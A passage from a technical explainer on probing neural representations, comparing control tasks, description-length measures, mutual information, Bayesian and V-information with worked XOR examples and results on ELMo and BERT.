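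Layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every sentence. At this layer, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real one, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on the sentence. Selectivity is therefore −2.6 points. The random tags still take nearly twice as many bits as the real tags, because the probe has to learn them word by word.

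The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. On layer 1, training pruned the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to try smaller probes by hand to get a similar contrast.

For the real task, both codes are shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2, while Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were more selective on layer 2. This disagreement depends on whether the experimenter subtracts the control result, and the switch from accuracy to bits does not explain it by itself. Subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength gives 602 kilobits for layer 2 and 419 for layer 1, so layer 2 again ranks higher.

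Codelength is also less sensitive than accuracy to the details of the probe. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten, but the real tags always had the shorter code. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% versus 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% versus 97.48%), while codelength gave the same ranking each time. But the codelengths are stable only for the real tags. On layer 1, the online code ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits for real tags and from 477 to 790 for random ones.

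Researchers still use the method. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies an online code to Chronos, a model of time series. To save computation, the experimenters keep updating one probe on a mix of old and new examples instead of retraining it at every block. They expect a selective probe to compress the real labels but leave the control labels at or above the length of the uniform code. Voita and Titov's probes would fail that test, since they compressed the random tags about tenfold on layer 1 of ELMo. The reference would be very different if the control task did not give a word the same label each time it appeared.

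Description length can also be measured for probes whose inputs are not activations. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) studied methods that score how much each word in a prompt contributed to a language model's answer. They tested whether the five highest scores reveal if the model answered from a supplied text or from memory. One of their measures was mutual information. Because they worried that estimates of it overfit, they also computed the online codelength per answer, which showed similar trends. When the text contradicted the model's memory, two widely used methods, one based on gradients and the other on attention, left about 91% of the uncertainty about the answer's source unresolved. A short code here means that the source is easy to predict from the scores, but it does not show whether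 the model itself represents the source.

### Trained and random networks

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy in which they had replaced all weights above layer 0 with random matrices. They used seven tasks, five of which appear here. Besides parts of speech, these ask for the type of a phrase, the grammatical relation between two words, the role of a phrase in an event (such as who did something), and whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The codelengths are for the online code, in kilobits:

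| Task | Accuracy on layer 1, trained / random (%) | Layer 0 | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0 / 90.3 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Role in an event | 91.9 / 84.4 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Same referent | 92.9 / 90.7 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, the random network's accuracy is within about two points of the trained network's, but its code is about 50% longer. Voita and Titov conclude that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This holds for compression ratios, but in bits the result depends on the task. Going from layer 0 to the random layer 1 brings 62% of the saving for parts of speech and 68% for grammatical relations, but only about a tenth for phrase types and roles. For roles, the variational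 code is even slightly longer for the trained layer 2 than for the random one.

### More labels can reverse the ranking

The length of an online code is the sum of the losses on the labels it encodes, so the representation that gives the shortest code may change with the number of labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found such a reversal between two layers of ELMo. The code was 14% longer on layer 1 than on layer 0 with 461 labelled examples, but 43% shorter with 474,838.

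They also constructed an example relevant to the difference between reading out and computing. Each input is a string of random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. (If the subset has two bits, the label is their XOR.) One representation contains the label, which noise sometimes flips, and the other contains only the raw bits.

Suppose each string has 100 bits and the noise flips one label in ten. With the noisy label, Alice has to send about 0.47 bits for every example to correct Bob's errors. With the raw bits, Bob can only guess at first, so each label takes about 1 bit. Once he has labels for 100 linearly independent strings, he can solve a system of equations to find the hidden subset, and Alice doesn't need to send any more bits. After 100 examples, the total is about 47 bits with the noisy label and 100 with the raw bits. After 1,000 examples,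 it is 469 bits with the noisy label and still 100 with the raw bits. Given enough labels, the description is shorter for the network that has computed nothing than for the one that has computed the answer imperfectly.

Whitney and colleagues proposed to fix the quality of the predictions and let the number of labels vary. The user chooses a tolerance ε, here a loss that counts as solving the task. The surplus description length is the total loss above that tolerance:

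surplus description length = ∑ max(0, *L*(*i*) − ε)

*L*(*i*) is the expected loss of a probe trained on *i* examples, and the sum runs over all *i*, without an upper limit. Once the loss stays below ε, more examples add nothing to the sum. If the available data is not enough to reach that point, the computed sum is only a lower bound, and the experimenter knows that the comparison is premature.

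In the case with 1,000 labels, the easy representation has a surplus of 8 + 54 + 0 = 62 bits at a tolerance of 0.2 bits. The hard one has accumulated 8 + 72 + 270 = 350 bits without reaching the tolerance, so its surplus is at least 350 bits. On ELMo, with a tolerance of 0.1, the surplus was 2.6 times as large for layer 2 as for layer 1, and layer 0 never reached the tolerance.

The result now depends partly on the choice of tolerance, as it did before on the size of the dataset. On the parity task, a probe given the noisy label reaches a loss of 0.5 bits almost immediately but never reaches 0.1 bits. Whitney and colleagues also point out that their measure, like the online code, still depends on the probe's design and training.

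### A curve of accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that description length depends on the prior. An experimenter can choose a prior that gives almost any probe a short description length, including one that nobody would call simple. They also doubt that a single number should set the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and they report the whole trade-off as a curve.

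"Pareto Probing" trains many probes on each representation and keeps those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and complexity. These probes form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, can summarize the results, but the paper advises against reporting it without the frontier itself. For linear probes, one of its measures of complexity is the nuclear norm, which reflects the size of the probe's weight matrix. For MLPs, it measures how many shuffled training labels the probe can memorize.

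The curves show the problem with looking only for simple probes. On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, vectors that only identify the word beat the language model BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm. The word's identity is the best clue to its tag, and a very simple probe can't use much else.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend harder tasks. For dependency parsing, where the probe finds the head of every word, they removed the part of a standard parser that processes context, so that information about context had to come from the representation. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, and 0.32 for word identities. BERT also scored highest in three of the other four languages, but fastText scored slightly higher in Marathi.

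### A short description can take a long time to run

In the million-word example, selectivity was practically the same whether the network had stored *a* XOR *b* or the probe had to compute it. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on a simple language for rules, in which a rule either copies one bit or combines two bits with XOR. If the network has stored the answer, the rule has to name one of 21 bits, which takes about 4.4 bits. If it hasn't, the rule has to name a pair out of 20, which takes about 7.6. Sending random labels for all the words takes about a million bits. Description length therefore favours the network that has stored the answer by only about 3 bits. With an MLP probe and an online code, the gap might be much larger, because ordinary training usually needs more examples to find an XOR than to find a single useful bit. Its size would then depend on how training works, not on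 how much computing remains to be done.

The length of a description doesn't always reflect how much computation it takes to use. A table of a million random labels has a very long description, but using it takes a single lookup per word. A short description can also require a huge amount of computation. Suppose the activations store a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes, and the label is one of the digits of the smaller prime. The network has done none of the factoring, but the description is still short, because a program that tries every possible divisor takes only a few lines. Once Bob has that program, Alice needs to send nothing more, because he can work out every label himself, although this would take far longer than the universe has existed.

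In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard measures of information overlook this difference because they assume an observer with unlimited computation. One of their examples is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits. Anyone with the key can reproduce the string. If the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the string from random bits without the key.

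They define a description length that admits only programs within a time limit *T*. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) states it as

MDL_T(*D*) = min over programs *P* within *T* of { length of *P* + expected cost of the data *D* given *P* }

A reasonable time limit rules out the program that tries every divisor. If no other fast program can find the primes, Alice has to send the labels almost in full. If the network had stored the smaller prime, a short, fast program could still read off the digit, so the time limit lets description length distinguish the two networks. Adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length has a weaker effect. Even 10³⁰⁰ steps would add only about 1,000 bits, which is little in a message with a million labels.

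A time limit can also make the best description longer. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes at each step. An observer with enough time only has to apply the rules. An observer without that time has to learn which moving shapes emerge and how they behave, which takes a longer program.

For an ordinary probe, description length and running time are fairly closely related. An MLP uses each of its weights once per input, so a small MLP cannot run a long computation. A decoder that uses the same weights many times, such as a language model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, can be small and still run a long computation. Even a probe with a strict time limit might be computing an XOR, an addition or a comparison itself.

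### Knowledge the decoder already has

The description length also doesn't count what Alice and Bob share at the start. They share very little if they start with a randomly initialized MLP, but if they start with a pretrained language model, they share everything that the model learned from its training data.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make use of this. They want to know whether fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task, teaches the model a new skill or only elicits one that it already has. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of the pretrained model and send the labels with an online code, updating the model as they go. The excess description length is

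excess description length = online codelength − *n* × (final model's average loss on new examples)

It estimates how much the model has learned from the labels that also helps on new examples. In the case with 1,000 labels and a final loss of 0.1 bits, it would be 162 bits for the easy representation and 450 bits for the hard one. With randomly shuffled labels, it is close to zero because nothing the model memorizes carries over to new examples.

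Eliciting a skill the model already has should take few bits. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", where the right response might be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A model that can produce all of these needs only an example or so to learn which kind is wanted. They also report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100, which means the model could do more with equally informative labels.

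This is useful for studying fine-tuning, but it creates a problem when a pretrained model is used to decode activations. Suppose the activations store two numbers and the label is their product. An MLP trained from scratch would need many examples to learn multiplication, so the code would be long. A language model that can pick out the two numbers and can already multiply might need only a few examples to learn that the label is their product. The code would then be about as short as if the activations stored the product itself. Donoway and colleagues warn that their measure does not reveal how a model arrives at its predictions.

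In principle, the description length could also count the bits Alice would need to send the pretrained weights. But a large model may take billions of bits to send, far more than any code could save on a few thousand labels. Every representation would then give a longer description than the uniform code, whether or not the network had computed the answer.

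## Is there any difference between containing an answer and allowing it to be computed?

Control tasks and description length both rest on the idea that activations can contain what is needed to compute an answer without containing the answer itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that this distinction disappears if we measure what activations contain by their mutual information with the answer.

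### The best probe gives the best estimate

The argument starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain a label is before we know anything else. For a label *T* that takes the value *t* with probability *p*(*t*), the entropy is

H(*T*) = −∑ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The English texts in the study use 16 part-of-speech tags, which would have an entropy of 4 bits if they were equally common. Some are much more common than others, so the entropy is 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy H(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activations *R*, and mutual information is the difference between the two:

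I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

Calculating this exactly would require the true probability *p* of each label given the activations, which nobody knows. A probe supplies approximate probabilities *q* instead, and its expected cross-entropy is

cross-entropy = H(*T* | *R*) + average KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The KL divergence, which also appears in the variational code, is zero when the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy therefore can't be lower than H(*T* | *R*), which gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

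I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − cross-entropy

In English, the best probe on the language model BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on the test set. By this estimate, BERT's activations hold at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits.

A better probe raises the lower bound on the mutual information but doesn't change the mutual information itself. In the XOR example, the linear probe on network A has a loss of 1 bit, so it shows only that the mutual information is at least 0. The MLP probe has a loss of about 0.01 bits, which raises the bound to about 0.99 bits, close to the true value of 1 bit. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. Some researchers prefer simple probes, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls this preference disputed, since a restricted probe may miss information that is present but hard to extract.

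Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task well enough to label new examples correctly only if the activations carry information about the labels. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, since people rely on it to learn words.

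They apply the same reasoning to the MLP probe that wrongly tagged "Systems" in company names as a plural. They argue that simple probes would misread the activations more often, because complex probes are more accurate overall. This is a good reason to prefer the MLP for estimating mutual information, but we can't tell from it whether ELMo or the probe combined the clues that led to the wrong tag.

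### As much grammar as the sentence

The data-processing inequality states that, for any function *c*,

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ I(*T*; *c*(*R*))

Applying *c* to *R* can't add information about *T*, because anyone who has *R* can apply *c* themselves. Likewise, a network computes its activations *R* from a sentence *S*, so the activations can't contain more information about *T* than the sentence does.

Now suppose that distinct sentences always produce distinct activations. Some function then recovers the sentence from the activations, so the inequality also applies in the other direction, and the sentence can't hold more information than the activations do. BERT's activations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and the same is true of any other property of the text.

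Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues support this assumption by pointing out that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share exactly the same vector. This argument treats activations as if they were drawn at random, but a network could in principle learn to discard differences between sentences. It also doesn't account for the limited precision of numbers in a computer.

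Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of the assumption for transformers that read text from left to right, which excludes BERT. If the network's components are sufficiently smooth and its initial weights are random, then with probability 1 any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. This remains true after any finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none with the same activations. From the activations of GPT-2, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. Their algorithm works through the prompt from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one produces the observed activations.

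Coarse rounding can break the assumption. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. (The same assumption is needed for a theorem about alignment maps, which translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm.)

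Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This also weakens the evidence from a successful probe. If the activations would hold the information whatever the network did with the text, we learn nothing about what the network did by finding it there.

We can compute either XOR network's activations from the other's, so by the data-processing inequality both hold the same one bit of information about the label.

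### Control functions

Since the total is the same as for the sentence, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues measure how much the activations add to a simpler source of information. They use a control function *c*, which deliberately removes part of what the activations hold. Theirs takes a token's activations, identifies the word, and returns a vector that is the same for that word in every sentence. The gain is

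gain = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

Unlike a control task, which changes the labels, a control function changes the activations. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the true gain is never negative. To estimate it, the experimenters trained one set of probes on BERT's activations and another on the word vectors, then subtracted the best BERT probe's cross-entropy from the best word-vector probe's.

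They did this with a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 MLP probes of varying size for each estimate. Their main control used fastText word vectors. One task was part-of-speech tagging, and the other was to name the grammatical relation between a word and its head, such as subject or object. These are the results for four of the languages, in bits:

| Language | Part of speech: BERT / fastText | Gain | Relation: BERT / fastText | Gain |
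|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 / 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 / 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Finnish | 0.25 / 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Turkish | 0.36 / 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 / 1.17 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the tags' entropy. It beat fastText on grammatical relations in all eleven, but by at most about 12% of the labels' entropy, in English. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline.

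That conclusion depends on what we compare the gain with. In English, the word vectors of the two words leave 1.00 bit of uncertainty about their relation, and BERT's activations leave 0.45, so the context in BERT's activations removes more than half of the uncertainty that the words leave. The gain looks small as a share of the total entropy because the words alone already remove most of that entropy.

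The negative gains must come from imperfect probes. BERT's activations identify the word, so a perfect probe on them could look up the word's fastText vector and do at least as well as the control. In Turkish, the actual probe did 0.13 bits worse than the control, so it missed at least that much information, apart from sampling error in the test set. The estimated gain therefore depends on both how much information the activations contain and how hard it is to extract.

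With perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that the whole sentence adds to the word. That is a fact about the language, so we would learn nothing about BERT from it. Any other network with distinct activations would have the same gain.

### Equal information, unequal difficulty

The argument is valid for an observer who knows the true probabilities and has unlimited computation. But such an observer would have no reason to train a language model, because the raw text is as good as any representation of it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that by their own definition it is "nonsensical" to look for syntax in BERT's activations. They suggest that BERT may instead make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but don't attempt one.

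A result from cryptography shows how large the difference in ease can be. Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, compares a random string *x* of *n* bits with a scrambled version *f*(*x*) of the same length. The function *f* is a one-way permutation, which gives every string a different scrambled version and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Since *x* and *f*(*x*) determine each other, they contain the same *n* bits of information. The task is to tell whether a random selection of the bits in *x* contains an odd number of 1s, which is XOR extended to many bits. A computer can do this in a single pass over *x*, but if one-way permutations exist, no efficient algorithm can do it from *f*(*x*) noticeably better than a coin toss.

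Finzi and colleagues list the data-processing inequality among three apparent paradoxes of information theory. The paradox can be seen in AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level from their rules, without any human examples. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, so by the standard measures the trained network contains almost no new information. An observer with unlimited computation would have no use for the network, because they could work out the best move from the rules, but for anyone else the training produced something new.

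*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), which builds on the mutual-information account of probing, notes that conditional entropy doesn't depend on how hard it is to compute the labels from the activations. The paper therefore measures V-information, which limits the observer to a chosen set of predictors.

### Two reasons for a low loss

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction within information theory. They rearrange the formula for the probe's loss:

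cross-entropy = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + average KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The entropy of the labels is fixed, so a low loss requires high mutual information, a low KL divergence, or both. Zhu and Rudzicz take high mutual information to mean that the representation is rich in knowledge, and low KL divergence to mean that the probe has learned the task.

The formula separates the contribution of the activations from that of the probe, but it doesn't show which of them computed the answer. For both the MLP probe on network A and the linear probe on network B, the mutual information is 1 bit and the KL divergence is about 0.01 bits. A probe that only copies a stored answer also needs a low KL divergence, because it has to learn which activation to copy.

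Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways to choose a probe. They measure both in cross-entropy and assume perfect randomization, so the control task's labels are independent of the activations and the control function's output is independent of the real labels. Both measures then estimate I(*T*; *R*), and their errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation.

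Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't meet this condition, because its random tags depend on the word, which can be identified from the activations. The control function based on fastText doesn't meet it either, because word vectors contain a lot of information about parts of speech.

Zhu and Rudzicz compared how selectivity and gain ranked probes across more than 10,000 settings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because measuring the same control in accuracy and in cross-entropy gave similarly low correlations, between 0.06 and 0.18. But with correlations this low, an experimenter who chose a probe by selectivity would often choose a different one by gain.

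### Observers with limited data

Having few examples can also limit an observer. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied two classes of points, each scattered around its own centre in a high-dimensional space. Their classifier estimates each centre from labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. They proved that, for any finite number of examples split evenly between the classes, discarding dimensions that don't separate the centres lowers the classifier's error, up to a small approximation. With 2,000 dimensions and 10,000 examples, their formula gives an error of about 26.0% in one setting. Halving the number of dimensions lowers this to 24.5%. With unlimited examples, the error is 22.7% either way.

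Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, build this limit into the definition of information. Their observer starts with a prior over possible probes, updates it on a dataset *d* and uses the result to make predictions. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(*R* → *T* | *d*) = H_θ(*T* | *d*) − H_θ(*T* | *R*, *d*)

The first term on the right is the observer's expected loss on new examples without the activations, and the second is its expected loss with them. The difference is negative if the activations make the observer's predictions worse.

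The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for Bayesian mutual information. In Pimentel and Cotterell's counterexample, a label depends on how far a number lies above or below its mean. An observer who knows this rule but not the mean has to estimate the mean from examples. If someone who knows the mean subtracts it first, the observer can use the rule right away. The ordinary mutual information stays the same because the subtraction is reversible. BERT's activations can help a probe in a similar way, because pretraining has already taught BERT things about language that the probe would otherwise have to learn from its own labelled examples.

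Pimentel and Cotterell measured how this information grows with the number of examples, from one to a whole collection of annotated texts, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. In English, the language model ALBERT made more information available than the similar models BERT and RoBERTa. With very few examples of English grammatical relations, the information from BERT-type models was negative, while fastText's was positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to overfitting, because the activations have many dimensions and the prior was weak. They also had to approximate the observer by its most probable probe, which may have made the observer overconfident.

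These curves also weaken an earlier conclusion from "Pareto Probing" that researchers need harder tasks than part-of-speech tagging. With few examples, tagging was hard enough to reveal differences between representations.

With unlimited data and a prior that allows for the true probabilities, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information, and the raw sentence is again as good as BERT. With limited data, the result depends on the prior. Suppose an observer of network A considers all 16 ways of labeling the four combinations of *a* and *b* equally likely. The observer knows a combination's label only after seeing an example, and otherwise predicts 50%. After *N* random examples, the observer has on average 1 − (3/4)^*N* bits of information, or about 0.94 bits after ten. Network B's third bit adds no new combinations, so the observer considers the same 16 possibilities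 and learns at the same rate. An observer who expects the label to be a copy of one stored bit would learn faster from B, while one who already expects the XOR of the first two bits would gain nothing from the third.

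## How much of the information can a limited observer use?

Bayesian mutual information limits how much data the observer has seen. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead limits what the observer can do with the activations. This observer may use only predictors from a set fixed in advance, such as all linear probes, but always finds the best one in the set.

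### A chosen set of predictors

Xu and colleagues call this set a predictive family, *V*. Each predictor *f* in it takes an input, here a vector of activations, and returns a probability for every possible label. It must also return probabilities when given no input, written ∅.

The family must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a predictor in *V* can output probabilities *P*, *V* must also contain a predictor that outputs *P* for every input and for ∅, so the observer can always ignore the activations. Logistic regression satisfies the condition because, with all weights at zero, the biases alone can produce any probabilities that the full model can.

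The V-entropy of a label *Y* is the observer's lowest expected loss, without the activations *X* or with them. V-information is the difference:

H_V(*Y*) = inf E[−log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*)]

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = inf E[−log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*)]

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

Each infimum ("inf") is the lowest loss that any predictor *f* in *V* has, or the value that the losses approach if no predictor reaches it.

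Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative. *V* always contains a predictor that receives the activations but makes the same predictions as the best predictor without them, so access to the activations can't raise the lowest loss. Enlarging the family can't raise either of the two entropies. If the predictors are classifiers with adjustable biases, H_V(*Y*) equals the ordinary entropy of the labels and stays fixed as the family grows, so V-information can't decrease.

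### Two observers of the XOR networks

Suppose *V* contains all logistic regression models. Without the activations, the best prediction for *a* XOR *b* is 50%, so H_V(*Y*) is 1 bit. On network A, which stores only *a* and *b*, the lowest loss is still 1 bit, so the V-information is 0. On network B, which also stores the answer, the linear probe with a weight of 10 had a loss of about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss as close to 0 as we like, so the V-information is 1 bit.

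Now let *V* contain all networks with two ReLU units. This family includes the MLP probe that computed XOR from *a* and *b*, and it also includes networks that pass on a stored answer. The V-information is 1 bit for both networks:

| Family *V* | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two ReLU units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All functions | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Logistic regression can tell the networks apart because it can't compute XOR itself. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) defines the V-entropy gap as H_V(*Y* | *X*) minus the ordinary conditional entropy. For logistic regression on network A, the gap is 1 bit, which means that logistic regression can't use any of the information the activations contain about the label.

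### Mutual information and R-squared

When *V* contains all functions, V-information is ordinary mutual information, because the best predictor then gives the true probabilities.

Another special case applies when the label is a number, such as a date or a distance. Let each predictor output a normal distribution with a variance of ½, whose mean is a linear function of the activations. In natural logarithms, the loss is then (*y* − μ)² + ½ ln π, where μ is the predicted mean. Without the activations, the lowest expected loss is the variance of *Y* plus the constant. With them, it is the variance that a linear regression leaves unexplained, plus the same constant. The constants cancel:

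I_V(*X* → *Y*) = variance of *Y* − unexplained variance = *R*² × variance of *Y*

*R*² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. Researchers who report the *R*² of a linear probe are therefore already measuring V-information, up to a constant factor.

### Computation can create usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference from mutual information with RSA, a method of encryption with a public key. Anyone with unlimited time could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with a label such as the topic. But if *V* is a family of ordinary language-processing models, they can predict almost nothing from the encrypted text:

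I_V(*t*(*X*) → *Y*) > I_V(*X* → *Y*) ≈ 0

Here *X* is the encrypted text and *t* is decryption. Decrypting the text increases usable information, even though it cannot increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. Similarly, a neural network that turns pixels into useful features increases the information usable by an observer with a linear classifier.

However, a transformation *t* cannot add usable information if the observer can already carry it out, meaning that for every predictor *f* in *V*, the family also contains one that first applies *t* and then *f*. Anything the observer can predict from *t*(*X*) it can also predict from *X*. For example, a linear map never adds V-information for logistic regression, but a layer with the two ReLU units from the XOR example adds 1 bit.

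If V-information rises from one layer to the next, the later layer must have carried out a step that the observer could not. In a language model, this holds only for the activations at all tokens together. A single token's vector also receives information from other tokens, so its V-information can rise because the network has moved an answer there from another token.

V-information also depends on the direction of prediction, while mutual information doesn't. When the four values of the pair (*a*, *b*) are equally likely, the pair and its XOR have 1 bit of mutual information. A linear model gets 0 bits about the XOR from the pair. But a linear model with a softmax gets 1 bit about the pair from the XOR, because the XOR narrows the four possible pairs to two and the model can represent this.

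The asymmetry can be much greater for functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rule 30, which updates each cell in a row of 0s and 1s using its own value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe that repeated steps of rule 30 are hard to reverse. A transformer reached the lowest possible loss when it predicted the row after eight steps from the starting row, but its loss stayed above the minimum when it had to predict the starting row from the final one.

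Xu and colleagues used V-information to order video frames. In 20-frame videos of digits moving deterministically, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't be used to order them. With an image-predicting neural network as *V*, they could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

### Estimating V-information from examples

The definition uses the true distribution of activations and labels, but an experimenter has only *N* examples. Xu and colleagues replace each expectation with an average over the examples and prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

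|estimate − I_V(*X* → *Y*)| ≤ 4ℜ_N + 2*B*√(2 ln(1/δ) / *N*)

The term ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity of the predictors' log-probabilities. It measures how well they can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the examples, much as a control task measures how well a probe can fit random labels. For many families of predictors, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. The constant *B* bounds the magnitude of the log-probabilities.

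Suppose no predictor may give any label a probability below 1/128, so that *B* is 7 bits. For 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.38 bits with 10,000 examples and 0.038 bits with a million. BERT's estimated advantage over word vectors for English parts of speech was only 0.16 bits, so 10,000 examples would be too few to confirm a difference of that size using this bound. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

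The bound assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution of interest. Words from the same sentence are not independent, so a text with a million words provides fewer than a million independent examples. The limit *B* also excludes logistic regression with unrestricted weights, because some of its predictors give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to 0. An experimenter can cap the weights, but the V-information for network B then falls slightly below 1 bit.

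The estimate also requires the best predictor in *V* for the examples at hand. Training can find it for logistic regression, but isn't guaranteed to for neural networks. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) estimate V-information with a fine-tuned language model and note that they have to assume training found the best predictor. They also assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution. If training stops short of the best predictor, the loss with the activations is too high, and the experimenter will usually underestimate the V-information.

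Even so, V-information is easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues point out that one popular estimator of mutual information can't return more than the logarithm of the number of examples in a training batch, and that the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

Experimenters often compare a representation with a simpler baseline, such as the word embeddings at the network's input, by training a probe on each and subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that the result can be negative even when the representation holds information the baseline lacks. For example, a representation might encode parts of speech only for words whose tag depends on the sentence, which is exactly the information missing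 from the embeddings. Such words are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would score lower than one on the embeddings.

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline and the representation side by side, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. With *C* for the baseline and *R* for the representation, the difference between their losses estimates

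I_V(*R* → *Y* | *C*) = H_V(*Y* | *C*) − H_V(*Y* | *C*, *R*)

In the XOR example, let *a* be the baseline and *b* the representation, and let *V* contain all networks with two ReLU units. A probe on *a* alone has a loss of 1 bit, because *b* determines whether the label equals *a* or its opposite, and a probe on *b* alone has the same loss. Each input therefore has 0 bits of V-information, and subtracting the scores gives 0. A probe on both can compute XOR and reach a loss of 0, so the conditional V-information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

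The result changes with the family and with what the baseline contains:

| Baseline | Representation | Family *V* | Scores subtracted | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | Two ReLU units | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| *a* | *b* | Logistic regression | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| (*a*, *b*) | *a* XOR *b* | Two ReLU units | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| (*a*, *b*) | *a* XOR *b* | Logistic regression | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

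In the first row, the representation scores 1 bit even though nothing in the network has computed XOR, because the probe computes it by combining *b* with the baseline. In the third row, the representation is already the answer, but it scores 0 bits because the observer could work out the answer without it. Conditional probing fixes the problem with subtraction, but experimenters still need to know what their probe can compute.

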